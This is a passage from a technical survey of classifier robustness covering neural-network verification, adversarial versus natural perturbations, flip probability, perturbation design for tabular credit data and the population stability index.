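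Splitting can double the number of cases for each neuron that might be on or off, so 50 such neurons could produce about $10^{15}$ cases. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers therefore either use looser limits or take far more computing time. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, combines splitting with limits that vary linearly with the input and are tighter than the fixed ones above.

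A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input within the radius that changes the class) or no answer before its time runs out. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), tools gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gained none for no answer and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally didn't know the right answers, so when two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. Webb and colleagues point out that fast verifiers certify only some robust observations. A missing answer is therefore not evidence of instability, and the share of observations with a certificate is a lower limit on the share that are robust.

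Rounding creates a further difficulty, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the software that runs the network rounds its numbers. Earlier editions of the contest allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to respect the limits exactly. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not count the result against a rival's proof. A certificate for the mathematical function may not guarantee what a particular computer will return very close to a boundary.

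Even a sound certificate guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same within the radius. That class may be wrong, and the predicted probability may still vary widely without crossing the threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, an applicant whose prediction ranges from 0.01 to 0.19 within the radius would still qualify for a certificate. The proof also applies to only one trained network, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness varies greatly between networks trained from different random starting points. Someone also has to decide which inputs count as similar. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) gives two examples of similar inputs that don't fit naturally into a radius: an image and a cropped copy of it, and two sentences that differ by one synonym.

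### What a failed search leaves unknown

Searching for a nearby change of class usually takes much less computation than proving that none exists. A successful search gives an upper limit on the boundary distance, because the nearest change is at most as far away as the one found, but a failed search gives no limit. If a search finds a change at a distance of 0.30 and a verifier rules out any within 0.20, the boundary distance is between 0.20 and 0.30. With the search alone, it could be anything up to 0.30.

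Search methods can closely estimate the distance to the nearest class change. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used verification to establish this distance for small networks, then compared it with the distances found by a leading search method. These were often within 6.6% to 13% of the minimum, which is accurate enough for many rankings of observations. But the verification tools of the time could not handle large networks, so the result is weak evidence about them.

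The CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates a lower limit without proving it. It samples gradients in the neighbourhood and fits an extreme value distribution, which statisticians use for maxima such as each year's highest flood. The fitted distribution gives an estimate of the steepest slope, and the radius is the margin divided by that slope. For a margin of 2 and an estimated slope of 10, the radius is 0.2. But if the samples missed a narrow region with a slope of 40, the Lipschitz argument supports a radius of only 0.05. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats this objection, which it credits to Goodfellow, that CLEVER approximates a lower limit statistically and so can't serve as a guarantee.

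### Rare failures that sampling misses

When a model has many inputs, random noise rarely points towards the nearest boundary. In $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation of length $R$ moves the observation only about $R/\sqrt d$ along any particular direction. The perturbation therefore typically needs a length of about $r\sqrt d$ to reach a flat boundary at distance $r$. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved that this relation also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found the same scaling for both kinds of noise in linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

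A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$. Suppose the boundary is flat and the noise is typically five times as long as the distance to the boundary. The noise then crosses the boundary less than once in $10^{28}$ draws, even though a perturbation one-fifth as long would cross it in the right direction. An analyst who drew 10,000 perturbations would see no flips and could conclude only that the flip probability is below about 0.03%.

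Experiments on CIFAR-10 show that deliberately harmful perturbations can do far more damage than random noise of similar size. Under random noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, ordinarily trained networks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark kept the correct class 97.6% of the time. Asante and colleagues tested their own ordinarily trained network against deliberately harmful perturbations of almost exactly the same maximum size, and its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 0.0%.

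The harmful perturbations matter when somebody has a reason to look for them, as a fraudster does with a model that screens payments. They also matter to a safety engineer who has to exclude even very rare failures, and who therefore needs a certificate. Even without an opponent, a miscalibrated sensor can push every reading the same way, and if that is towards the boundary, a test with independent random noise will badly underestimate the risk. An attacker doesn't need full control of the input either. According to *Robustness of classifiers*, if someone can choose the worst combination of $m$ random directions, the length needed to change the decision falls to about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the boundary distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, 30 directions reduce it from 55 times the boundary distance to about ten.

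### Why distance is a poor guide to natural errors

Most errors in a loan application are not introduced by an adversary. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argued that worst-case definitions are too strong for ordinary inputs, and that practical networks are unlikely to satisfy them. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) objected more specifically that the distance to the boundary can rank observations in the wrong order. One observation may be close to a boundary in a single direction, while another is slightly further from boundaries in every direction. The second is safer when measured by distance, but random errors are more likely to change its class.

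Suppose two variables have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. With a single straight boundary 1σ away, the flip probability is $\Phi(-1)=0.16$. Now put boundaries to the left, right, above and below, each 1.1σ away. Each variable stays between its two boundaries with probability $1-2\Phi(-1.1)=0.729$, so the flip probability is

$$1-0.729^2=0.47.$$

The boundary distance has gone up by 10%, yet a flip is three times as likely. Different shapes can also give different risks at the same distance:

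| What changes the class | Boundary distance | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both variables rise by more than 0.71σ | 1.0σ | 0.06 |
| One particular variable rises by more than 1σ | 1.0σ | 0.16 |
| Either variable rises by more than 1σ | 1.0σ | 0.29 |
| Either variable moves more than 1.1σ up or down | 1.1σ | 0.47 |

The discrepancy can grow with the number of variables. If ten variables each have a boundary 2σ above and another 2σ below, the flip probability is 37%, compared with 2% for a single boundary at that distance.

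The size and direction of the errors also matter. Suppose two applicants are both one unit of income from the boundary. One applicant's income comes from a payroll record with a standard error of 0.5 units, and the other's is a rough estimate with a standard error of 2 units. Their flip probabilities are 2% and 31%. Measuring distance in standard deviations of each applicant's own error would correct this. The ranking would then be exactly right for a linear model with two classes and normal errors, but the measure still wouldn't account for the shape of a curved boundary.

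Scher and Trügler also consider using the probability density of the errors at the nearest boundary point instead of the distance. In the worked example, this density is 61% of its peak value for the observation with a single boundary and 55% for the one with four, so it would still rank the observations in the wrong order. The flip probability depends on the density everywhere beyond the boundary, not just at the nearest point.

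### Flowers, radar signals and fog

Scher and Trügler compared the two scores on three classifiers. For Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, they kept two classes and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of separately trained decision trees. For Ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, they trained a neural network on 32 variables. They drew 10,000 perturbations for each test observation and used search programs to find the nearest change of class.

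On both datasets the scores ranked some observations differently. Flip probabilities from 20 repetitions of the sampling correlated at more than 0.999, so sampling error did not cause these differences. Agreement between the scores varied with the assumed size of the errors, and the size at which they agreed best depended on the classifier. The actual size of the errors depends on the application, so an analyst cannot count on close agreement. Changing the correlations between the errors, with their total variance fixed, altered the flip probabilities on Iris but had little effect on Ionosphere.

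Scher and Trügler invented these errors for illustration, but their third example used real estimates of uncertainty. A neural network used hourly data from 2022 on ten weather variables to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be below 10 km. The weather data came with ten alternative reconstructions of the atmosphere for each time. The spread among these gave every test observation its own error distribution, including the correlations between variables.

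Many of the fog predictions had a flip probability near zero, and none had one above 0.5. The near-zero values are useful because they identify forecasts that do not depend on the uncertainty in the weather data. The absence of values above 0.5 may show only that the boundary was fairly straight on the scale of the errors. With a straight boundary and symmetric errors, no flip probability can exceed 0.5, because the observation itself lies on the side of its predicted class. The error model also assigns no error to at least one direction, because there are ten variables and ten reconstructions can differ in at most nine independent directions.

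None of the three examples tests which score better predicts actual reversals. For natural errors, the argument for flip probability is based on its definition, and the score is only as good as the assumed error distribution. If that distribution is reasonable, an insurer could, as Scher and Trügler suggest, use the score to check each decision and send the less robust ones to a person before a rejected customer challenges the result.

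### Whether sampling fails with many inputs

Scher and Trügler restrict their method to problems with few dimensions, because exploring the whole neighbourhood of an observation would take too many samples in a large input space. Finding every region where the class changes would take that many samples, but estimating the flip probability would not, because its standard error doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

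A follow-up study, Schweimer and Scher's *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions* (2022), supports the less restrictive view. It calculates exact flip probabilities for models made of decision trees. The cut points of the trees divide the input space into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same class. The flip probability is the sum of the probabilities that the errors move the input into each box of a different class. On images of handwritten digits shrunk to between 9 and 100 pixels, estimates from one million random samples per image differed from the exact values only from the third decimal place on.

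The exact calculation became impractical sooner than sampling did. If each of 25 variables has just one cut point, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, boxes. For a forest of five shallow trees and images of 25 pixels, the calculation took 2.5 to 15 minutes per image. Keeping only the boxes near the observation reduced the time to between 1 and 99 seconds, with an error of at most one percentage point. The method is still useful for small tree models because it gives exact answers where the gradient-based estimators do not work.

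With many inputs, it does get harder to describe the errors realistically and to rule out rare failures. Scher and Trügler suggest proving that the flip probability is below a chosen limit, instead of proving that no flip exists. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) had already taken a similar approach, measuring how common harmful inputs are within the radius. Its tool gave high-confidence statistical certificates where yes-or-no verifiers reached no conclusion. Such a certificate suits natural errors better than deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one of the harmful inputs it allows.

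### High confidence on a steep surface

The earlier observation B combined 95% confidence with a steep surface. Asante and colleagues prove that this combination has no limit. A prediction can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss while the surface around it is arbitrarily steep. Their proof uses a linear model with two classes and the margin

$$m(z)=A-n\,u^\top(z-x_0),$$

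where $u$ is a direction of length one. The margin at $x_0$ is $A$ and the slope is $n$, and nothing ties the two numbers together.

The theorem guarantees that the surface is steep, but not that the class changes nearby. With $A=100$ and $n=50$, the surface is steep but the decision boundary is two units away. Changing the class within a distance $r$ requires a slope above $A/r$, which the same construction allows. The proof shows that such models exist, but not how often trained networks resemble them.

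The paper's experiments address that question indirectly. Asante and colleagues altered each training image without changing its meaning, for instance by shifting it or erasing a patch, and divided the change in the network's raw outputs by the change in the image. If the altered image lies in the neighbourhood, this ratio cannot exceed the local Lipschitz constant. A high ratio therefore proves that the surface is steep, but a low ratio may only mean that the alteration missed the steep direction. Mirroring an image can change most of its pixels, so the bound applies to mirrored images only if the neighbourhood is large.

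They then applied adversarial training to only 20% of the images in each batch. On CIFAR-10, choosing the images with the highest ratios gave 38.5% accuracy under harmful perturbations. Choosing by margin gave 31.9%, no better than the 32.0% from choosing at random. This suggests that a neighbourhood contains useful information that the margin lacks. Each result is an average of three runs. The ordinarily trained network's accuracy was 83.5%, well below the 95% in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, so the advantage might differ for better-trained networks.

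### Changes that a person can explain

The smallest change that alters an observation's predicted class is often hard to interpret, because it may adjust almost every variable by a tiny amount. In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) look for changes that are small and easy to describe. Their method penalises the size of the change and the number of variables altered. It penalises altering two unrelated variables more than altering two that usually move together, such as income and credit limit.

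The method was tested on misclassified observations, to find changes that would give the correct class. In breast cancer data, minimising distance alone altered an average of 28.2 of the 30 variables, while the method altered 7.5. In another example, a model gave a customer a 0.430 probability of buying insurance. The method raised this to 0.500 by altering three of the 85 variables, whereas a rival method altered eight. The largest alteration was to relationship status. That helps to explain the prediction, but relationship status doesn't drift through rounding or measurement noise, so the example is of little use for judging instability. The method is more useful for judging instability when the change is smaller than the precision of a measurement. The analyst then knows which variable to measure more carefully.

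Kuriabov and colleagues also use these searches to compare whole models. For each observation, they record which other classes the search can reach without exceeding a limit on the total penalty. They tested four models on 100 handwritten digits, ten of each. The scores below are the average number of wrong classes the search can reach, divided by ten, so the highest possible score is 0.9.

| Model | Low budget | Medium budget | High budget |
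|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.278 |
| Decision tree | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Random forest | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.280 | 0.737 | 0.900 |

The neural network was the most accurate on the original images, but at the high budget the search could turn practically any digit into any other. Kuriabov and colleagues conclude that the random forest is the most robust of the four models. The evidence for the neural network's weakness is solid, because the search found actual changes of class. There is much weaker evidence that the forest is robust, because the search needs gradients and so ran on neural networks trained to imitate the other three models. A change counted only if it also changed the original model's decision. If the imitation was poor near a boundary, the search would miss real changes. The forest's scores are therefore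 lower limits on its vulnerability, and a search designed for trees might find many more changes.

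## How the choice of perturbations changes the result

A volatility score depends on both the model and the perturbations. For a table of customers, the analyst has to decide how much noise to add to each customer's data and what counts as a small change to a category such as marital status. Prakash R and colleagues propose a method for each decision, and in their credit data some of the choices affect which model looks least stable.

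### Equal noise and adaptive noise

Raw perturbation, the paper's simplest design, adds the noise described earlier, which is the same size for every customer. Values that land outside the range of the original data are moved back to the nearest end of that range. This prevents negative payments, but it also makes customers at the edge look more stable. If a customer's last payment was zero, half of the draws are negative and move back to zero, so they change nothing. On a smooth surface, this halves the average squared change from that variable, which cuts its volatility by 29%.

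Adding equal noise to every observation also works poorly for skewed variables. Suppose bills have a standard deviation of 70,000 Taiwan dollars, so that a 2% budget gives noise with a standard deviation of 1,400. This is trivial for a customer who owes 300,000, but for one who owes 1,000, the noise exceeds the whole bill almost half the time.

Adaptive perturbation gives less noise to customers in crowded parts of the data. It divides each variable into bins using quantiles, measures the standard deviation within each bin and smooths the results with a rolling mean. If $s_q$ is the smoothed spread in the customer's bin and $\sigma_j$ is the variable's overall standard deviation, the new noise scale is

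$$\tilde\sigma_{ij}=\frac{s_q}{\min(\max_q s_q,\ \sigma_j)}\,\sigma_j .$$

If the widest bin has a spread of 50,000 and the customer's bin has a spread of 2,000, the scale is $2{,}000\times70{,}000/50{,}000=2{,}800$. A 2% budget then moves the bill by about 56 dollars instead of 1,400. If the widest bin's spread is larger than $\sigma_j$, the scale is $s_q$, and customers in the sparse tail can get more noise than under the raw design.

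The same budget therefore means different things in the two designs. At a 5% budget, the three credit models' average volatilities under adaptive noise were about 30% of those under raw noise. When Prakash R and colleagues perturbed numbers and categories together, the logistic regression was the most stable model under raw noise, but under adaptive noise the boosted trees were about as stable.

Another approach is to convert each value to its quantile, add noise to the quantile and convert back, which also makes changes smaller where the data are dense. *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* (2024) compared XGBoost models under several kinds of noise. Two of the models looked similar when noise was added to the raw values, but quantile noise and noise from a fitted model of the data separated them better. This shows that raw noise can hide a difference between models,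 but not which ranking is right, since that would require an independent measure of stability.

Data density is only a substitute for knowing the actual errors. If a bank rounds every bill to the nearest 1,000 dollars, the rounding error is about the same size for everyone, so equal noise describes it better. Scher and Trügler recommend modelling the errors separately for each application and, where necessary, for each observation. A temperature sensor, for example, may be noisier at high temperatures than at low ones.

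### Whole numbers

Some variables, such as age in years, take only whole numbers. Prakash R and colleagues round their perturbed values so that a model is not penalised for erratic behaviour at values that never occur. But rounding also removes any noise smaller than 0.5. If age has a standard deviation of nine years, a 5% budget changes it in 27% of draws and a 2% budget in only 0.5%. Payment status, which runs from −2 to 8 in the credit data, changes even less often. If its standard deviation were 1, a 5% budget would change it only when a draw fell at least ten standard deviations from zero.

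They therefore had to increase the noise for these variables to test them at all. But the smallest possible change to payment status is a whole step on a short scale, and such a step may be a good reason to predict a higher risk of default. So high volatility from this variable is weaker evidence of a fault than high volatility from a 1% change in a bill.

### Changing a category

Categories have no natural distance between them. Shuffling, a simple method, replaces a customer's category with one drawn at random according to how common each category is. It doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones, and it can create combinations that make no sense, such as a Sunday that is also a working day.

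Prakash R and colleagues instead define the pseudo-distance between two categories of a variable as the absolute difference between their average outcomes. They divide it by the largest such difference for that variable, so the two most dissimilar categories are always 1 apart. The distance between two customers is the sum of these distances over the categorical variables, with optional weights. With $p$ variables and a budget $b$, a perturbation may move a customer to any combination of categories that occurs in the training data and lies within a distance of $bp$. The algorithm picks one of these combinations at random and accepts it with a probability that the analyst sets. Otherwise the customer stays the same.

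The acceptance probability directly affects the score. If changing a category always moves the prediction by 0.05, accepting every change gives a volatility of 0.05, while accepting half of them gives $0.05\times\sqrt{0.5}=0.035$.

The credit data have three categorical variables: sex, education and marital status. The average default rates in the paper give these distances:

| Change | Difference in default rate (percentage points) | Scaled distance |
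|---|---|---|
| University to high school | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| University to graduate school | 3.8 | 0.21 |
| Married to single | 2.3 | 0.97 |
| Married to "others" | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Moving from married to single counts as almost the largest possible change, even though it makes about the same difference to the default rate as moving from university to high school. This is because scaling stretches the small differences between marital categories to fill the range from 0 to 1.

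At the paper's budget of 20%, the total distance allowed is $0.2\times3=0.6$. Customers cannot change sex, which has a distance of 1, or move between married and single. They can move only among the three named levels of education and between married and "others". Changes of sex and moves between married and single become possible at nearly the same budget, about a third, so an abrupt rise in volatility there could come from this rule and not from the model.

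With noise only in the numeric variables, at a 5% budget, the boosted trees were slightly more volatile than the neural network. Adding category changes at 20% made the network the least stable model, because it relies more on the categorical variables.

### Similar outcomes do not make categories similar

The pseudo-distance closely resembles the value difference metric, which Stanfill and Waltz introduced in 1986. In its simplest form, that metric adds up the absolute differences between two categories' outcome probabilities. With two outcomes, such as default and no default, the sum is exactly twice the difference in default rates, so the two measures are identical after scaling. Wilson and Martinez illustrate the metric in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions* with the example of identifying apples, where red is closer to green than to blue because apples are often red or green.

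Measuring the distance between categories by how similar their outcomes are is sensible for a classifier that looks for similar past cases. A perturbation, however, is meant to represent a small change in a person's circumstances or a plausible recording error. Suppose students and retired people both default at a rate of 10%, so their pseudo-distance is zero. Among students, the rate is 5% for people with small debts and 15% for people with large debts. Among retired people, it is 15% for small debts and 5% for large debts. Changing a student with small debts into a retired person should therefore triple the predicted risk, but the test would count this justified response as volatility. The test could also turn a 20-year-old student into a 20-year-old retired person, because the restriction to observed combinations covers only the categorical variables, not age.

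Prakash R and colleagues acknowledge that their distance may not match an expert's view, and they advise caution about perturbing categories that are strongly linked to numeric variables. They saw no reason to assume such links in the credit data, but age and marital status are probably linked.

A distance based on the other variables would separate students from pensioners. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) describes measures that compare how a second variable is distributed within each category. One of them takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the proportions. If 90% of students are under 30 and 10% are between 30 and 60, while 10% of pensioners are between 30 and 60 and 90% are older, the distance is $\tfrac12(0.9+0+0.9)=0.9$. Its weakness is that the distance between any two categories is zero if the two variables are independent.

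For recording errors, the most direct solution is the transition matrix that Scher and Trügler suggest, which lists the probability of each category turning into each other one. An audit of old application forms could supply these probabilities. If clerks wrongly enter 2% of married applicants as single, the perturbations should change 2% of married applicants to single, however much the two groups' default rates differ. Levene and Harris leave categories unchanged because, they argue, altering a person's gender completely changes the meaning of the record. This avoids implausible changes, but it would have missed the neural network's greater sensitivity to categories in the credit data.

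### Variables that move together

Customers with a large bill in one month usually have a large bill in the next. Perturbations can follow this pattern or ignore it, and the formula $b\sqrt{g^\top SPSg}$ from earlier shows the effect on volatility. Suppose a prediction rises by 0.10 for each standard deviation of the latest bill and by 0.08 for each standard deviation of the previous one. The correlation between the bills is 0.9 and the budget is 5%. The volatility is

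$$\text{independent noise:}\quad 0.05\sqrt{0.10^2+0.08^2}=0.0064,$$

$$\text{correlated noise:}\quad 0.05\sqrt{0.10^2+0.08^2+2(0.9)(0.10)(0.08)}=0.0088.$$

Correlated noise usually moves both bills the same way, so their effects add up. If the second effect is −0.08 instead, the last term becomes negative and correlated noise gives a volatility of 0.0022. Independent noise still gives 0.0064, because that result doesn't depend on the signs of the effects.

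The case with opposite signs matters because a model may respond mainly to the difference between two bills, which shows whether the debt is growing. If each bill has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.45. Independent noise at 5% moves the difference by 0.071, or 16% of its standard deviation, while correlated noise moves it by 0.022, or 5%. Correlated noise at this level moves any weighted sum of the variables by 5% of its standard deviation, but independent noise can move the difference between closely related variables by a much larger percentage.

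Prakash R and colleagues measured the average volatility of their models both ways, using a 5% budget and perturbing only the numeric variables:

| Model | Raw, correlated | Raw, independent | Adaptive, correlated | Adaptive, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.422 | 0.378 | 0.118 | 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.456 | 0.159 | 0.152 |
| Neural network | 0.499 | 0.426 | 0.149 | 0.139 |

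The paper does not state the units of the scores, so only the comparisons are informative. Correlated noise raises the score of every model, by 12–17% in the raw design and 5–10% in the adaptive one. This suggests that related variables mostly affect the predictions in the same direction. The order of the models is the same in all four columns, so the choice of perturbations hardly matters for ranking these three. It could matter a great deal for an individual customer whose data lie in a region where the model responds to differences between bills.

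Correlation between the perturbations can change the volatility scores even at low budgets. In the worked example, correlated noise gives 37% more volatility than independent noise, and this ratio is the same at budgets of 5%, 1% and 0.1% because the budget multiplies both results. The paper, however, argues that an analyst can ignore correlation at low budgets because independent noise then barely distorts the data. That is true only of the correlation matrix, where independent noise at 5% lowers a correlation of 0.9 to 0.898.

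Two variables can be correlated without their errors being correlated, so correlated noise is not always the better choice. If a clerk types each month's bill separately, the typing errors are independent even though the bills are not. Independent noise is then the right choice for testing whether a typing error could change the decision. Correlated noise is better for testing whether the model treats similar customers similarly.

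The correlated design also captures only linear relationships and needs a suitable noise scale for each variable. Both problems arise in astronomy. Clarke, Yip and Nikolaou (2026) studied programs that infer the gases in a planet's atmosphere from its spectrum in *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes*. Carbon dioxide that raises the reading at a wavelength of 4.3 micrometres also raises the readings at 4.2 and 4.4, so changing one reading alone can produce a spectrum that no atmosphere would have, and the programs can respond erratically to it. Clarke and colleagues therefore changed neighbouring readings together, using a bell-shaped curve 0.1 micrometres wide. The width that best fit the correlations in simulated spectra was 0.101 micrometres.

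Their method leaves out links between distant wavelengths, such as the two places where sulphur dioxide absorbs light. It also scales the whole shift by the noise of the central reading. At one edge of a spectrum, shifting a noisy reading by three standard deviations moved its less noisy neighbour by 3.7 of that neighbour's standard deviations. Adaptive noise can cause a similar mismatch in credit data if one of a customer's bills falls in a crowded bin and the next in a sparse one.

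### Choosing the budget

Small budgets can miss jumps, as shown earlier, so the budget can change which customers look unstable. The table below compares two customers. One is a tenth of a standard deviation away from a jump of 0.2 on an otherwise flat surface. The other is on a smooth slope of 0.4 per standard deviation.

| Budget | Volatility near the jump | Volatility on the slope |
|---|---|---|
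| 2% | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.080 | 0.040 |
| 20% | 0.111 | 0.080 |
| 40% | 0.127 | 0.160 |

The customer near the jump looks more stable at a budget of 2%, less stable from 5% to 20%, and more stable again at 40%, a pattern that is visible only when scores are compared across budgets.

The size of the noise can also change how whole models rank. Suppose one model's predictions follow a straight slope and another's follow the same slope in small, equal steps. If the noise is much smaller than the width of a step, most of the stepped model's predictions don't change, but the few near an edge change so much that its average volatility is 1.84 times that of the straight slope. If the noise is much wider than a step, the two models have nearly equal average volatility. Boosted trees may therefore look less robust than smooth models under small perturbations but similarly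 robust under larger ones.

When Prakash R and colleagues perturbed only the numeric variables, the boosted trees had the highest average volatility at low budgets. The neural network's volatility rose faster and was similar to that of the trees at a budget of 5%. Under adaptive noise, the trees' volatility approached that of the logistic regression as the budget grew, but the logistic regression remained the most stable.

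Large budgets cause the opposite problem, because they penalise a model for responding to real differences between customers. With correlated noise at 100%, a perturbed customer differs from the original by about as much as one customer typically differs from the average. A useful model should give such different people different predictions. The upper limit should therefore depend on the application, for instance on the largest recording error the bank expects.

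When a test looks for the worst-case perturbation, rankings also depend on how large the perturbation can be. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at several limits on the change to each pixel. Among four methods of robust training, adversarial training had the lowest error (38%) at the smallest limit and the highest (92%) at a limit eight times as large. They also proved that for any two separate sets of limits, one can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every limit in the first set and the other at every limit in the second. Of 22 recent papers they checked, 12 reported results for only one limit.

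### What a robustness curve can hide

Plotting the score against the budget avoids the choice of a single value, but summarising the curve can bring the problem back. Levene and Harris plot their ratio of noisy to clean error for noise from zero to one standard deviation. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$f(x)=d+(a-d)\exp\!\big(-e^{-b(x-c)}\big),$$

where $x$ is the noise, $d$ and $a$ are the lowest and highest levels, $b$ is the steepness and $c$ is the point where the curve rises fastest. They mark the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before that point. They also calculate a robustness index, which removes $a$ and $d$ and measures how much of the noise range each curve spends below the others. All noise levels in the table are in standard deviations.

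| Data | Noise that doubles the error | Noise at the knee | Error ratio at the knee | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.41 | 17.6 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.26 | 6.8 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | not reached | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.19 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

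The network for cancer deaths ranks first on the index, yet its error doubles at the lowest noise level of the five, equivalent to shifting the calendar year by about six months. The heart disease network ranks fourth, although its error never doubles. This happens because the index removes the vertical scale and compares the shapes of the curves, which makes it a poor measure of how much a given amount of noise increases the error. The fitted curve for cancer deaths eventually rises to 242 times the clean error, so a doubling is less than 1% of the way up.

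The fit can also be poor for small perturbations, which matter most. For the breast cancer dataset, the fitted curve starts at a ratio of 0.88, although the ratio without noise must be 1. Levene and Harris recommend the doubling point for the two regression datasets and the knee for the three classification datasets. But the knee for breast cancer is at zero noise, so it gives no usable limit. The measured curve is a better guide than either the doubling point or the knee.

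The share of input values that receive noise also affects the result. For the handwritten digits, the error doubles at a noise level of 0.15 if every pixel is noisy and at 0.46 if each pixel has a one-in-four chance of being noisy. A perturbation budget therefore also needs to specify how many variables change at once.

### How unrealistic inputs mislead

Training data do little to constrain a model's predictions where there are no data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, illustrate this with two variables that have a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affects the outcome. They trained random forests on 200 such cases. Near the data, the forests correctly showed almost no effect of the second variable. In the empty corners, where one variable is high and the other low, changing the second variable changed the prediction. A test that shuffles one variable moves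 many cases into those corners, so it finds a sensitivity that would rarely affect a real case. In another simulation, linear models still ranked the variables correctly, while forests and neural networks overstated the importance of the correlated ones.

Hooker and Mentch studied shuffling, which moves values much further than 5% noise does, so their warning applies most strongly to large budgets and to shuffled categories. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) adds that even when variables are independent, a test can produce unrealistic inputs if it spaces its values evenly across the range of a skewed variable with outliers.

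Unrealistic inputs can also make a model look more stable than it is. The prediction of a boosted tree model stops changing once an input passes the last cut point, so perturbations that leave the range of the data may have no effect. If these perturbations replace realistic ones that would have crossed a cut point, the volatility score falls.

Both kinds of error appear in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tool, AURORA, searches for harmful perturbations instead of drawing random ones. Silva, Maia and colleagues applied it to a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, which was 99.7% accurate on clean data. The detector uses two numeric variables and two categorical ones, protocol and connection state. Each categorical variable is encoded as several columns, one of which should be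 1 and the rest 0.

Without constraints, a search method called HopSkipJump changed the prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 records, but it did so by putting values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain only 0 or 1. A version that converted its results into valid records changed the prediction for only 42.9%. The unconstrained figure therefore greatly exaggerates how easily this method can fool the detector.

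AURORA corrects for this by discounting changes that are invalid or too large, which reduces the 81.8% to 0.12%. It then calculates a score out of 100 by subtracting the average of three percentages: the discounted rate of changed predictions, the discounted success rate at forcing a chosen class, and the relative loss of accuracy. The results were:

| Search methods | Average over methods | Worst case |
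|---|---|---|
| Realistic constraints | 65 | 13 |
| No constraints | 83 | 73 |

The unconstrained methods now make the detector look safer than it is. They mainly tested impossible records, which the discount almost removes, so the score of 83 gives little evidence about possible ones. Silva and colleagues cite this as an example of how an unsuitable test can lead a user to wrongly judge a model robust.

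However, the two rows differ in their methods as well as their constraints. The realistic set also includes A2PM, which takes account of the data's distribution and changed 89.2% of the predictions. Without A2PM, the average score recalculated from the published results is about 82, almost the same as the 83 without constraints, and the worst-case score is about 56 instead of 13. Most of the gap between the two rows therefore comes from adding a stronger method suited to tabular data.

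The realistic score may understate instability because every method except A2PM searched without constraints and repaired the records afterwards. The repairs may have undone harmful changes that a better search would have kept. The score can also include implausible records. AURORA's limit on plausible size is about 4.03, and changing one category counts as 2, so a perturbation can change both the protocol and the connection state without any discount, even if the new values never occur together in real traffic. Prakash R and colleagues allow only observed combinations, which would exclude such records.

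## From individual scores to unstable regions

Once an analyst has chosen the perturbations, every observation gets a volatility score. The analyst then looks for what the customers with the highest scores have in common, so that the bank can collect more data on such customers or constrain the model's behaviour for them. Prakash R and colleagues do this by comparing the most volatile observations with the rest, one variable at a time, and by fitting a decision tree to the scores.

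### Comparing the worst 10% with the rest

The comparison starts by sorting the observations by volatility and separating off the top 5% or 10%. The analyst then divides each variable into bins and works out what share of each group falls into each bin. If $p_k$ is the share of the volatile group in bin $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of the rest, the population stability index (PSI) of the variable is

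$$\text{PSI}=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Suppose 80% of the volatile customers have a latest bill below 10,000 Taiwan dollars and 20% have a larger one, while the shares among the rest are 40% and 60%. Then

$$\text{PSI}=(0.8-0.4)\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+(0.2-0.6)\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6}=0.28+0.44=0.72.$$

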